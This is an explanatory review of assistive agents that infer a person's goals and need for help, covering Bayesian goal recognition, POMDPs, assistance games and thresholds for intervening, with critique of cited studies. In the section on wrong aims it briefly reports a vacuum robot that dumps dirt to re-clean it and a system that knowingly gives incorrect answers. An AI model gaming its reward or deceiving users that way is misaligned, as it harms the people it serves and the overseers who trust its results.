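# Assistive agents that infer when a person needs help: partial observation, asymmetric information and safety

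## What do the helper and the person each not know?

An assistive agent is a machine or program that acts to make someone's task easier, safer or faster. Examples include a robot that brings parts to an assembly worker, a powered wheelchair that corrects its user's steering, and a program that guesses which folder a computer user wants. The agent is the *helper*, and the human it serves is the *person*. Most of the methods come from robotics and automated planning. The subject also belongs to AI safety, because a helper has to serve an aim that nobody has written down for it in full. AI safety researchers call this the value alignment problem.

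Many helpers wait for orders. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, argue that giving a robot its tasks can itself be a burden, and they cite user studies in which people preferred robots that learn their habits by watching. A helper that learns this way acts on incomplete information, and so does the person, though this is less obvious.

Shen, Hu and Zhang (2026) motivate *Proactive Assistance Agent with Online Goal Recognition* with the example of a mobile robot next to a warehouse worker who is concentrating on her job. The robot cannot keep interrupting her with questions, so it has to judge from her movements whether she is heading for the loading area or preparing items for transfer.

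A powered wheelchair under *shared control* combines the user's joystick commands with the machine's own. If the user pushes the joystick towards a doorway with a desk beside it, the push could mean that they want to leave the room or pull up at the desk. If the controller wrongly infers that they want the desk, the chair will slow down and turn while they are still trying to leave. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), a design for shared control of a mobile robot, addresses conflicts in which the controller predicts movement towards one goal while the user steers towards another.

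### Three gaps in knowledge

In both scenes the person knows the goal and the helper does not. Patel and Chernova grade robots by how little they know about the person's goal and how she will pursue it. At the lowest level the robot knows both, as on an assembly line with a fixed order of steps. At the next level it knows only the goal, and at the top it knows neither. Their model also includes internal states, hunger and fatigue, which change how much a goal is worth to her (a cooked meal is worth more to someone hungry). In *More Than Irrational* (2025) the helper sees the whole task environment and the person's actions, but not her beliefs or her mental limits, such as a fading memory.

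A helper can also have information that the person lacks. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot about to pull an item off a top shelf at high speed. Its depth cameras and force sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed and that the stack will topple into the aisle. The operator on the floor cannot see this, but she knows how much a blocked aisle matters to her compared with a faster pick, and the robot does not have that information. "Neither player holds both pieces," as Tong puts it, and whether the stack falls depends partly on whether she would act on a warning. In Tong's software example, a coding agent finds a hidden bug that a proposed change will expose, and the executive who supervises the agent has no way to check.

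Each may also not know what the other has seen or done out of sight. A robot that goes to another room for parts misses what the worker does meanwhile. The worker, who may never have asked for help, may not notice that the robot has already dealt with the next item on her list. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, point out that earlier mathematical analysis of assistance assumed that both sides see the full state of the world. Without that assumption, what the person can conclude from her observations depends on knowing how the helper behaves. For example, an empty shelf suggests that the robot has been there if its job is to clear shelves, but not if its job is to restock them.

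*Partial observation* means seeing only some of the facts that matter, through limited or noisy sensors. *Asymmetric information* means that each side knows something relevant that the other does not. The two often occur together, but not always. For example, two people in the same fog both see very little, but neither knows more than the other.

### Belief and Bayes' rule

A helper that cannot see the goal can still list the possible goals and attach a probability to each. This set of probabilities is its *belief*, a technical term that implies nothing about a mind. Bayes' rule gives the new belief after an observation. For each goal, the helper multiplies the old probability (the *prior*) by the probability that a person with that goal would do what it has just observed (the *likelihood*). It then divides by the total, so that the new probabilities (the *posterior*) add up to 1. For a goal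 $g$ and an observed action $a$:

$$P(g \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(a \mid g')\,P(g')}$$

Suppose the warehouse robot initially assigns a probability of 0.5 each to "loading area" and "preparing items", and the worker then steps towards the loading area. Someone going there would take that step with probability 0.8, and someone preparing items with probability 0.2. Multiplying the initial probabilities by these gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, so the probability of "loading area" rises to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10) = 0.8. These numbers are invented, but Shen and colleagues illustrate their method with a similar shift, from 0.5 to about 0.8 within a few steps, for a simulated person in a grid world.

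The result depends heavily on the prior. If the worker visits the loading area only one time in ten at this hour, the same step raises the probability from 0.1 to about 0.31, and "preparing items" remains more likely. A second step in the same direction would raise the earlier 0.8 to about 0.94, but only if it is independent evidence. Someone walking round a pallet takes several misleading steps for a single reason, and a helper that treats each step as independent will assign a very high probability to the wrong goal.

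The likelihood is the weak point because the helper has to obtain a model of how people with a given goal behave. Sometimes the observations are unreliable too. *Towards Probabilistic Inference of Human Motor Intentions by Assistive Mobile Robots* (2025) explains prior, likelihood and posterior for a wheelchair controlled by brain signals. The readings are noisy, so the wheelchair must infer which movement the user intended before it can infer where she is going.

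### From belief to action: the POMDP

A robot with a belief of 0.8 in its guess about what a worker is doing may still do better not to act on it. Suppose clearing a path to the loading area saves her 10 seconds if the guess is right, but delays her by 50 seconds if it is wrong, because the robot has moved things she needs. The expected gain is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2 seconds, so the robot should leave the path alone.

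The standard model for such choices is the *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). It describes one agent that acts repeatedly without seeing everything. The *state* is whatever affects what happens next, including what the agent cannot see. In the wheelchair example, it consists of the wheelchair's position, the desk, the doorway and the user's goal. An *action* changes the state with certain probabilities. The agent then receives an *observation*, such as the next joystick push, which is a clue to the state. A *reward* is a number that measures how good or bad the step was. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. A solution is a *policy*, a rule that picks an action for every possible belief about the state to maximize the expected total reward. Such a policy can give up some reward now for a better observation.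 Shen and colleagues mention a robot that predicts better if it stays close to the person but helps more if it goes elsewhere.

In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) restrict the POMDP to the case where the person's goal is the only part of the state the helper can't see. The person picks a goal from a finite list and keeps it. The helper sees the world and all the person's actions, the two take turns, and the helper can choose to do nothing. Each goal defines an ordinary decision problem, and the helper doesn't know which one it faces. They prove that even in this restricted case, finding the best policy is as hard in the worst case as it is for POMDPs in general, so builders of helpers use approximations.

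Fern and colleagues prove that one of their approximations, a rule that looks only one step ahead, does nearly as well as a helper that knows the goal. But the proof holds only if the person always notices and uses good help and a useless action never hurts her, so it does not cover the wheelchair turning towards the desk. They also tested helpers from their framework with people in two game-like computer environments, and report that the participants had substantially less work to do.

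*Uncertainty-Resilient Active Intention Recognition for Robotic Assistants* (2025) describes a robot that helps a worker assemble an insect hotel from coloured parts by finding and bringing the ones that are missing. The robot isn't given the worker's plan or a rule that links plans to parts, so it infers both the plan and what the worker needs by solving a POMDP. It detects the worker's actions only after they have happened. The robot succeeded in all 20 runs of one scenario, but the worker spent an average of 227 of the 344 seconds, about two thirds of the time, waiting for parts.

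### The assistance game

Fern and colleagues treat the person as part of the environment, whose behaviour has to be predicted. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the person as a second decision-maker. The paper starts from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from someone's behaviour what reward that behaviour serves. A robot that watches people in the morning can learn in this way that they like coffee, and its goal should then be to get coffee for them rather than for itself.

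In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, now usually called an *assistance game*, a person and a robot both observe the state of the world and each other's actions. At every step they receive the same reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where $s$ is the state, $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the person's and robot's actions, and $\theta$ represents what the person cares about. Only the person observes $\theta$, while the robot starts with a prior over it. Because both earn more reward when the robot knows more about $\theta$, the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, without any separate instruction to do so.

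A person may choose a less valuable action to teach a robot what she wants. In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two office items, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and a staple $1-\theta$. If $\theta$ = 0.49, she slightly prefers staples, and working alone she would make two of them, worth 1.02. But a robot with no other information would infer that she likes staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot infers that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items but gains about 4 on the robot's. A helper that assumes every action is an efficient pursuit of a goal will misread people who are trying to show it something.

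Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the game reduces to a POMDP in which the current state and the robot's belief about $\theta$ are enough for the best joint behaviour. Their evidence is the proofs and a small navigation problem in which an algorithm, not a person, produced the demonstrations. The reduction stays manageable because $\theta$ is the only private information in the game. In the version that Emmons and colleagues study, both sides keep observing things that the other may not, and finding the best pair of policies is far harder in general. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proposes a shortcut for the simpler game, in which planning assumes that the robot will be unsure of the goal for one time step and certain from then on. This is exact when each action identifies a single goal, which the joystick push between doorway and desk does not.

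### Wrong aim or missing knowledge

A *misaligned action* is one that works against what the person wants. It can result from either a wrong aim or a missing fact. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues retell a textbook example of a wrong aim, in which a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt dumps the dirt out and cleans it up again. More sensors would not help, because the robot is already doing what it is rewarded for. The wheelchair that turns towards the desk has the right aim but lacks a fact, and it would go through the door if it had that fact.

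Researchers disagree about which of these failures to call "misalignment". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, reserves the term for a system that knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and classes harm that a system causes without realizing it as "mistakes". Under that definition, the wheelchair's error counts as a mistake. *Disentangled Sequence Clustering for Human Intention Inference* (2021), a wheelchair study, instead attributes wrong assistance to a misalignment between the robot's internal model and the user's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that misalignment in AI comes entirely from asymmetric information, since designers who could describe the correct reward could program it in. That seems too strong, because it assumes that a machine will pursue whatever reward its designers write down, and the DeepMind paper's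 example of misalignment is a system that gives answers it knows to be incorrect.

Research on assistive helpers mostly concerns missing knowledge, because in models such as the assistance game, the helper has the right aim from the start. The person may also be the one who lacks knowledge. In the broken bracket example, the robot has the decisive fact that the operator is missing.

### Knowing the goal is not knowing that help is needed

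A helper can infer a person's goal correctly and still be a nuisance, because most people pursuing most goals don't need help. A person has a *need for help* when they will fail, or succeed only with great difficulty, unless someone steps in. *Smart Help* (2024) contrasts two helpers in a simulated home. The ordinary one infers the user's goal and takes over, which can make the user uncomfortable. The better one also estimates which goals the user can manage alone and helps only with the others.

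A person who is plainly mistaken may still not need help. In *MindHelper*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) set up simulated homes in which a character, David, is wrong about where the apple is. The robot should stay silent while the mistake doesn't affect what he is doing, but fetch the apple from the refrigerator once he looks for it and can't find it. Their best system achieved a precise intervention rate of 36.63%, while general models that process images and text stayed below 12.05% when used directly.

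Patel and Chernova measure this by comparing what happens with the robot present to what would have happened without it, then subtracting the change in effort from the change in value. Help that saves no effort and achieves nothing extra scores zero, however accurate the robot's guess, and a wrong action that the person has to undo scores below zero. Researchers can run the same morning with and without the robot in a simulator, but not in a real household, where they need other evidence that help was unnecessary.

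The 2021 wheelchair study used healthy, experienced drivers. They also hit nothing, so the researchers assumed that none of them ever needed assistance. Shared control was off during the drives. Afterwards the researchers calculated how often it would have intervened and counted every intervention as a mistake. Two learned models of the driver's intention gave significantly lower rates of mistaken intervention than a model that assumed constant velocity. This method would not work for drivers who sometimes need the chair's help, since some interventions would be right.

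## How does a helper work out what a person is trying to do?

To apply Bayes' rule, a helper needs a likelihood for each goal. One way to get likelihoods is to record many people pursuing known goals and count what they did. Without recordings, a helper with a map and a planning program can calculate how someone with each goal would sensibly behave, then compare that with what it observes. Researchers in automated planning call this *goal recognition*. The version in this section goes back to Ramírez and Geffner, who in 2009 turned it into a problem that an ordinary planner can solve.

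### From extra steps to probabilities

The helper starts with a list of candidate goals. For each goal it works out the cost of the best route from where the person started, and then the cost of the best route that includes the steps she has already taken. The difference, $\Delta_g$, is how far she has gone out of her way if $g$ is her goal. The helper turns this extra cost into a likelihood:

$$P(\text{observed steps} \mid g) \propto e^{-\beta \Delta_g}$$

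The number $\beta$ sets how efficient the helper expects people to be. With $\beta = 1$, which is in effect what Shen and colleagues use, every wasted step divides the likelihood by about 2.7. With $\beta$ close to 0, detours hardly affect the likelihood, so the helper's belief barely changes.

Suppose a warehouse worker is 10 steps from the loading area and 10 steps from the shelves where she prepares items. She takes three steps, which leave her 7 steps from the loading area and 9 from the shelves. A trip to the loading area would still take 10 steps in total, so the extra cost is 0 and the likelihood is proportional to 1. A trip to the shelves would now take 12, so the extra cost is 2 and the likelihood is proportional to $e^{-2}$, or 0.135. If both goals started at 0.5, the probability of the loading area rises to 1 / 1.135, about 0.88. (The numbers are invented.)

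The calculation assumes that the person is fairly efficient, that she plans with the same map as the helper, and that her real goal is on the list. If her goal is missing, the probabilities still add up to 1, so the helper can become very confident in whichever wrong goal best fits her movements. Fern and colleagues say they don't know how a helper could learn the list by observation, because it never sees a goal directly. They expect designers to write the list in advance.

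The basic method also assumes that the helper sees every step. In 2011 Ramírez and Geffner extended it to missing and noisy observations, and to people who see only part of their surroundings. For each goal, their program simulates many trips and estimates the likelihood of the available observations as the fraction of trips that match them.

### Keys and doors

Shen and colleagues test goal recognition in a grid of rooms with coloured doors, each of which opens only with a key of the same colour. In one example, a simulated person wants to reach a goal behind the blue door, but the helper doesn't know whether she wants that goal or another one behind the red door. Without help she needs 17 steps, because she first has to fetch the blue key from a far corner.

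Her first steps lead towards a key, so the helper tracks her progress at two levels. Shen and colleagues use the word *subtask* for each change to the surroundings, such as picking up a key or unlocking a door. The helper calculates her extra cost for each possible subtask, which gives the probability that she is on her way to do it. It also counts how many subtasks each goal would still require afterwards and compares this with the minimum for that goal. A subtask that makes the plan longer than necessary is evidence against the goal. The helper then combines the two levels:

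$$P(g \mid s) = \sum_c P(g \mid c)\,P(c \mid s)$$

where $s$ is the current state and $c$ runs over the subtasks. Whenever either of them completes a subtask, the person may change her plan. The helper therefore starts a new comparison with its latest belief as the prior, which stops it from counting the same steps twice.

As the simulated person moves towards the blue key, the helper's estimate of the probability that she is heading for the goal behind the blue door rises from 0.5 to about 0.8. The helper fetches the key and unlocks the door. The person sees that the door is open, changes her route and reaches the goal in 11 steps instead of 17.

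The helper doesn't simply serve the most likely goal. For each subtask it can do, it estimates how many steps the person would save under each goal if the subtask were already done. It weights these savings by its belief and picks the subtask with the highest total:

$$\text{payoff}(c) = \sum_g P(g \mid s)\,\big(C_g - C'_g\big)$$

$C_g$ is the person's cost of reaching $g$ now, and $C'_g$ is her cost once $c$ is done. Suppose that opening the blue door would save her 6 steps if she wants the goal behind it, and opening the red door would save her 9 if she wants the other goal. If the helper gives each goal a probability of 0.5, the expected saving is 4.5 steps for the red door and 3 for the blue door, so it chooses the red door. If it gives the blue door's goal a probability of 0.8, the expected saving is 4.8 steps for the blue door and 1.8 for the red door, so it chooses the blue door. Picking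 up a key saves no steps by itself, so the helper looks ahead and counts the steps saved by opening the door that the key unlocks.

This rule ignores the time and other resources the helper needs, a gap that Shen and colleagues partly acknowledge. It gives full credit for a door on the far side of the grid even if the person will reach it before the helper does.

### What the inference added

Shen and colleagues ran the helper on grids of 9 to 25 rooms with two to six candidate goals. They report 500 test cases, although their percentages match a total of 507. The helper saved an average of 13.71 steps and shortened the trip in 64.69% of cases. In the rest, it either made no difference or lengthened the trip, and the published success rate doesn't separate the two.

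The helper cut the total number of steps by about a quarter. The table for a later test gives 54.55 steps without help and 40.84 with it, a difference of exactly 13.71. The paper's main table gives the average without help as 40.04 steps, which would make the saving about a third. That figure is almost certainly a copying error, because the row of unaided step counts is identical, to two decimal places, to the row of success percentages for the simplest helper.

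The closest competitor was a helper that commits to a goal once its probability passes a threshold and never reconsiders. It saved 12.03 steps. With only two goals, it was slightly ahead, saving 14.53 steps compared with 14.42 and helping in 77% of cases compared with 70%. With three or more goals, it fell behind.

Early commitment fails when the route to one goal passes another. Suppose the person has to go through the red door to reach either goal, but her real goal is further on, behind a green door. Until she passes the nearer goal, her steps are efficient for both, so her movements give very little evidence of which one she wants. Shen and colleagues report that the threshold helper tends to favour the nearer goal at this point and keeps serving it after she has walked past. A helper that keeps updating can recover quickly. If she walks two steps beyond the turning for the nearer goal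 and would need two more to come back, her route to that goal would be 4 steps longer than necessary, which divides the goal's likelihood by about 55.

The comparison is harsh on thresholds, though. Shen and colleagues set theirs only 0.05 above an even split, so with six goals the helper commits for good at a probability of about 0.22. That is closer to a guess than to a conclusion. A threshold of 0.8 might have done much better, or it might have left the helper waiting too long, and their results can't settle which. (When a helper should step in is the subject of the next section.)

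A third helper used the same payoff rule but did no goal recognition, treating every goal as equally likely throughout. It still saved 10.14 steps, so about three quarters of the benefit came from opening doors that were useful on average. Recognizing the goal saved about 3.6 more. Bad recognition was worse than none, since a helper that picked the most likely goal after six observed actions and stuck with it saved only 9.93 steps.

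Shen and colleagues then made the simulated person less predictable by replacing some of her moves with random ones. The table shows the average number of steps she took.

| Share of random moves | No help | Belief-weighted helper | No goal recognition | Threshold helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.55 | 40.84 | 44.41 | 42.52 |
| 0.1 | 63.59 | 47.29 | 49.65 | 51.34 |
| 0.2 | 75.25 | 50.55 | 51.75 | 59.62 |
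| 0.3 | 90.58 | 57.69 | 60.09 | 69.32 |
| 0.4 | 112.52 | 65.35 | 69.11 | 64.11 |
| 0.5 | 143.84 | 76.18 | 78.26 | 87.07 |

They claim that their helper did best at every noise level, but at 0.4 the threshold helper took fewer steps (64.11 against 65.35). The threshold helper's result improved between 0.3 and 0.4 while every other helper's got worse, so the 64.11 could be due to chance or another error in the table. More importantly, the helper that did no goal recognition was never more than 4 steps behind theirs, and was only 1.2 behind at a noise level of 0.2. When the person's behaviour is noisy, most of the saving comes from help that would suit several goals.

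The person in these experiments was simulated and, apart from the random moves, always followed the best plan and replanned as soon as a door opened. Real people's detours are less random, since they take habitual routes or look for a key where they wrongly think they left it. The helper also saw the whole grid and every move and, unlike the person, could walk through walls. Shen and colleagues leave partial observation to future work, although their opening example of a robot beside a busy worker depends on it.

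### Why a short-sighted helper can do well

The payoff rule selects the best single subtask now and doesn't plan a sequence. Fern and colleagues prove a guarantee for a one-step rule, which helps explain why choosing one subtask at a time can be enough.

Planning ahead properly takes a great deal of computation. Finding the best policy in Fern and colleagues' *hidden-goal* model, a restricted POMDP, is PSPACE-complete, even if every action has a fully predictable result. Such problems can be solved with a reasonable amount of memory but, as far as anyone knows, not in a reasonable amount of time. The proof relies on an unusual case in which the person's actions reveal nothing about her goal until it is too late to use the information. Fern and colleagues call such cases "quite pathological", since people's actions usually reveal what they want.

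They therefore define a narrower *helper-action* model. Before each of the person's actions, the helper offers to make one action easier, for example by opening one of the doors in front of her. She takes that action and gains a point if it suits her goal, and otherwise does something else and loses nothing. They measure the helper's *regret*, which here is the number of offers she turns down, since a helper that knew her goal would never make a wrong offer.

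Under one short-sighted rule, the helper keeps a list of the goals consistent with everything the person has done so far, and offers the action that suits the goals with the largest total prior probability. Each time the person rejects an offer, the total prior probability of the goals on the list falls by at least half. If the offered action suited goals with half or more of that probability, those goals drop out, because someone pursuing one of them would have accepted. If it suited less than half, the action the person took instead also suited less than half, because the helper offers the most widely suitable action, and only the goals that fit the person's action stay on the list.

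After $n$ rejected offers, the goals still on the list therefore have a combined prior probability of at most $2^{-n}$. The true goal $g$ is always among them, so $P(g) \le 2^{-n}$, which gives $n \le \log_2 (1/P(g))$. Averaged over goals, the expected regret is at most the entropy of the prior, a standard measure of uncertainty:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{regret}] \le \sum_g P(g) \log_2 \frac{1}{P(g)} \le \log_2 |G|$$

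where $|G|$ is the number of goals. With eight equally likely goals, the person turns down at most three offers, however long the task. With 226, the number of folders in one of their tests, she turns down at most seven. A helper that doesn't know the prior can treat all goals as equally likely and still stay within $\log_2 |G|$. Fern and colleagues also construct a case in which no helper can expect fewer than half that many rejections, so a cleverer rule could not improve much on this one in general.

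A single mistake by the person can break this guarantee, because the rule permanently removes any goal that doesn't fit one of her actions, possibly including the one she actually has. For practical use, Fern and colleagues replace the strict list with a Bayesian update in which poor actions are unlikely but possible, similar to the exponential formula above. Their helper first assumes that the person acts nearly optimally, then adjusts to her habits from one task to the next.

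Twelve computer science graduate students tested the helper. In the first game, players crossed a grid in which every cell had four doors, and the helper could open one door at a time. Two versions of the helper reduced the number of actions by 55% and 51%. Opening doors at random would have reduced it by 25%, and knowing the goal from the start would have reduced it by 78%. The students said they liked that the system tolerated roundabout routes, and it still reduced the number of actions by about half when they took them.

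The second game was a kitchen with eight recipes, where players could not simply ignore the helper's actions, so the guarantee no longer applied. Fern and colleagues barred the helper from pouring ingredients because pouring can't be undone. One version waited until one recipe was clearly the most likely and saved 54%, while a version that acted more readily saved 64%. The students never played without help, so the savings in both games were measured against a calculated ideal player working alone and may be underestimates for people who play imperfectly. The sample was also narrow, with twelve graduate students playing two simple games.

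### Inferring goals in simulated homes

A household offers many more possible goals than a setting with two rooms behind coloured doors. In a benchmark called Watch-And-Help, a helper first saw a recording of someone doing a chore in a simulated apartment and then helped with the same chore. *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) removes the recording in a version called *Online Watch-And-Help*, so the helper has to infer the goal while the chore is under way. This version has five kinds of chore, such as setting a table or stocking a fridge, and 661 distinct goals. The helper may be unsure which objects the person wants, how many of them, and where they should go.

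Planning for hundreds of goals at every step would be too slow, so NOPA, the helper that Puig and colleagues built, uses a neural network to propose 20 plausible goals based on how the apartment has changed since the start. A planner predicts the person's next 15 steps for each goal. If the person does something outside the predicted plan, the helper discards that goal. It draws 20 new goals when none remain or the 15 steps are up. The helper estimates the probability that an object or placement is part of the person's goal as the fraction of remaining proposed goals that include it.

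NOPA then looks for something useful to do that doesn't require knowing the whole goal. Unlike the payoff rule in the grid of doors, its scoring takes the helper's own time into account. Suppose it could fetch a plate in 6 steps and the person would need 20. If three quarters of the proposals include the plate, the expected saving is 0.75 × 14 = 10.5 steps, and after subtracting the helper's 6 steps the score is 4.5. If only a quarter include it, the score is 3.5 − 6 = −2.5 and the helper should leave the plate alone. (The numbers are invented, and the full score also includes a penalty for moving things unnecessarily.)

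When NOPA inferred that a person wanted plates on a table but couldn't tell which table, it handed her the plates. It also put back a fork that turned out to be unnecessary. Without the penalty for moving things, it made 11.2% more unnecessary changes to the apartment.

NOPA sped up the chores more than every other method tested except a helper that knew the goal. Another method ignored the person's actions and did whatever was most often useful across randomly drawn goals. It gave little speedup, although the similar helper in the grid of doors did well, probably because an open door helps with many goals while a salmon on the kitchen table helps with very few. Goal recognition is therefore more useful when the possible goals have less useful work in common.

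Puig and colleagues also had 10 participants control the main character in 40 trials, some alone and some with one of three helpers. The ranking of the helpers stayed the same, and NOPA's speedup didn't differ significantly from its speedup with a simulated person. With only 10 participants, a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

More recently, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, trained small language models to make the same kind of inference in a single pass, without a planner running alongside. During training the model writes several hypotheses $m_i$ about the person's goal and gives each a probability $q_i$. A separate planner or a larger language model estimates how likely her observed actions $a$ would be under each hypothesis, and how plausible the hypothesis was to begin with. The model's reward is:

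$$R = \sum_i q_i \big[\log P(a \mid m_i) + \log P(m_i)\big] - \sum_i q_i \log q_i$$

For a given set of hypotheses, this reward is highest when each $q_i$ is proportional to likelihood times prior, as Bayes' rule requires. In effect, the model learns to imitate this calculation without training data labelled with people's real goals. The prior keeps the model from proposing a goal that includes every object in the house, which would fit almost any action. The last term rewards the model for spreading its probability over several hypotheses.

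In Online Watch-And-Help, a model with four billion parameters gave a speedup of 19.1% after this training, up from 2.3%. GPT-5.2 reached 9.4% and Gemini-3-Flash 17.7%, both without their slower reasoning modes. When Zhang and colleagues allowed only one hypothesis at a time, the speedup fell to 10.3%, because the helper committed too early. Without the reward for spreading probability, it fell to 5.2%.

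GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash failed in the opposite way on a simpler grid test. Their predictions changed so often that the helper kept turning round and never picked anything up, so they gave no speedup. The trained models gave speedups of 23.0% and 24.5%, but the comparison was uneven because only the trained models were told in their instructions that the simulated person always goes for the nearer object first.

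Twelve participants from Johns Hopkins University also did four household chores in the simulator. The trained model sped them up by 19.7%, which was not significantly different from the 23.4% with Gemini-3-Flash. The untrained version of the small model sped them up by only 2.6%. This is good evidence that the training helped, and that the benefit extends to real people using a simulator. Zhang and colleagues used NOPA's method for choosing helpful actions but did not test NOPA itself, so the results don't show that MindZero is better than NOPA.

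These household tests also provide little evidence about how a helper copes when it can see only part of the home. Puig and colleagues state that both sides see the full state of the apartment and that only the goal is private. Zhang and colleagues describe the same benchmark as partially observable, yet their sample input to the language model lists the contents of the fridge and every cupboard. Such information makes it much easier to infer the person's goal. In one example, when the person walked towards the dishwasher, NOPA immediately ruled out goals involving apples and salmon because there were none in it. A real robot that couldn't see into a closed dishwasher would have to keep considering those goals.

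### When the person acts to be understood

All of these helpers assume that the person does her task without considering what the helper will infer from her actions. Researchers call such a helper *literal*. But a person who knows that a robot is watching may choose an action because of what it will convey, as in the earlier example of the person who made one paperclip and one staple. This is called *pedagogic* behaviour. A *pragmatic* helper takes into account that she may have chosen an action in order to be understood.

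*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* shows that a literal robot can go badly wrong even in a tiny task. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks, and two blocks are already stacked. The wide shape needs two more blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person places the next block and the robot places the last one.

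Suppose she wants the wide shape and puts her block at the side. For the wide shape this is the only good move. For the tall shape it is one of two equally good moves, so a literal robot gives it a likelihood of one half. If $b$ is the robot's prior probability for the wide shape, the posterior is:

$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

With a prior of 0.2 this comes to only 0.33, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that she wants the tall shape and adds the side block. If the prior is below one third, she gets the wrong shape whatever she does. Assuming she is more rational doesn't help, because the formula already assumes she never makes a bad move. The paper calls such a robot *incorrigible* in the short term, meaning she cannot correct it.

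The pragmatic robot reasons one level further, by considering how a person would act with a literal robot that sometimes makes mistakes. Someone who wanted the tall shape would put her block on top, because that would make her goal clear to the literal robot. Someone who wanted the wide shape would put it at the side, which gives her the best chance of getting that shape. Each move therefore indicates a single shape, so the pragmatic robot can be certain after one move, whatever its prior. Signalling doesn't hinder the person, since both moves were equally good for building the tall shape. The paper proves that this reasoning gives the best possible joint behaviour in every game where each goal has its own signal and signalling doesn't hinder the task.

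The proof assumes a person who is almost perfectly rational and notices very small differences in how the robot would respond. In the block example, if the robot strongly expects the tall shape and the imagined literal robot rarely makes mistakes, the two moves lead to nearly the same result for her, so only an extremely precise person would favour the right one. Someone who wants the tall shape but hasn't thought about the robot may well put her block at the side first. The literal robot, with its prior of 0.2, would still build the tall shape, but the pragmatic robot would confidently build the wide one.

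Earlier critics similarly argued that pragmatic robots depend more heavily on a correct model of the person. The paper answers that a pragmatic robot at least responds to what the person does, so she has some control over the result. This is an advantage for someone who knows the convention or has time to learn it. We don't know whether people would learn it, because the evidence consists of proofs and calculations for the block example, with no human participants.

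## How can a helper tell whether the person needs help?

Suppose a helper knows that a woman in her kitchen wants to make coffee, but not whether she needs help. She may be managing well. She may be slow but prefer to do it alone, perhaps because she is relearning the skill after an injury. Or she may be stuck for a reason the helper can't see, such as when a jar lid is too tight for her grip or she is wrong about which cupboard the coffee is in.

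A person who needs help can look the same as one who doesn't. In *When Should Robots Intervene?* (2026), participants play a nurse who chooses items for a patient in a simulated hospital warehouse, and some choices require them to interpret blood pressure values or dietary restrictions. Someone who pauses at a table may be thinking or lost, and a robot sees the same pause either way. Waiting for a request doesn't solve the problem if people are reluctant to ask. *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots* (2025), a study of assembly work, lists automatic detection of need as future work.

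### A threshold for stepping in

Let $p$ be the probability that the person wants the help that the helper is about to give. If she wants it, stepping in brings a benefit $B$. If she doesn't, it costs her $C$. Staying out counts as zero. On average, stepping in is worth

$$pB - (1-p)C$$

which is positive only when

$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

Suppose that fetching a cup saves her 10 seconds if she wants it and costs her 40 if she doesn't, because she has to put it back and find her place again. The threshold is 40 / (10 + 40) = 0.8. At a probability of 0.75 the helper loses her an average of 2.5 seconds per attempt, and at 0.85 it saves her 2.5. (The numbers are invented.)

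In this rule, $p$ is the probability that she wants help, not the probability that she has a particular goal. If the helper is 95% sure that she is making coffee, but only 60% of people making coffee in her situation would want help, then $p$ is 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. Better goal recognition could raise this to 0.6 at most, still well short of 0.8.

An action that can't be undone has a much larger $C$. With $B$ still at 10, a $C$ of 990 puts the threshold at 0.99, and a $C$ of 9,990 puts it at 0.999. At that level, small errors in the helper's estimate matter a great deal. If it calculates a probability just above 0.999 when the true probability is 0.99, it will act and lose an average of 90 per attempt. It is usually safer to remove such actions from the helper's options, as Fern and colleagues did when they barred their kitchen helper from pouring.

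The threshold can also be very low. If the person may be about to come to serious harm and a warning would barely inconvenience her, $B$ might be 990 and $C$ 10, and the helper should speak up whenever the probability that she needs help is above 0.01.

$C$ is easy to underestimate because it includes more than the work of undoing wrong help. *Smart Help* adds the practice and self-esteem that a person loses when a machine does something they could have done themselves. Caglar and Sreedharan (2024), in *HELP! Providing Proactive Support in the Presence of Knowledge Asymmetry*, point out that a needless warning adds mental load and may lead the person to ignore later warnings, even correct ones.

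The rule leaves out the options of asking her first (a later section adds this) and waiting a little for more evidence.

### What the person can do alone

Earlier household helpers, including NOPA, assumed that the person could do everything the helper could. In 2024, *Smart Help* dropped this assumption. Its simulated person has six abilities, each a number between 0 and 1: how high she can reach, how much she can lift, and how well she can open things, close them, switch them on and switch them off. The helper can't see these numbers. One neural network estimates them and her current goal from the last few observations, and another chooses the helper's actions.

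In one example, the simulated person carries a potato to the microwave but can't open the door. Opening it is the *bottleneck*, the one step that stops her from finishing. Both helpers open the door, but the one trained only to complete goals also switches the microwave off later, while the full version leaves the rest to her.

The designers produced this restraint through the reward, choosing its values without measuring anyone's discomfort. During training, the helper earned 20 points for completing one of the person's goals but lost 30 if she could have managed it alone. Needed help scored +20 and needless help −10, so helping raised the expected score whenever the probability that she needed it exceeded 10 / (20 + 10), or one third. This calculation ignores a small penalty for each step and a penalty of 20 for an unfinished task, which would lower the threshold further. A helper presented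 as considerate of people's feelings therefore had an incentive to act even when the person could probably cope alone.

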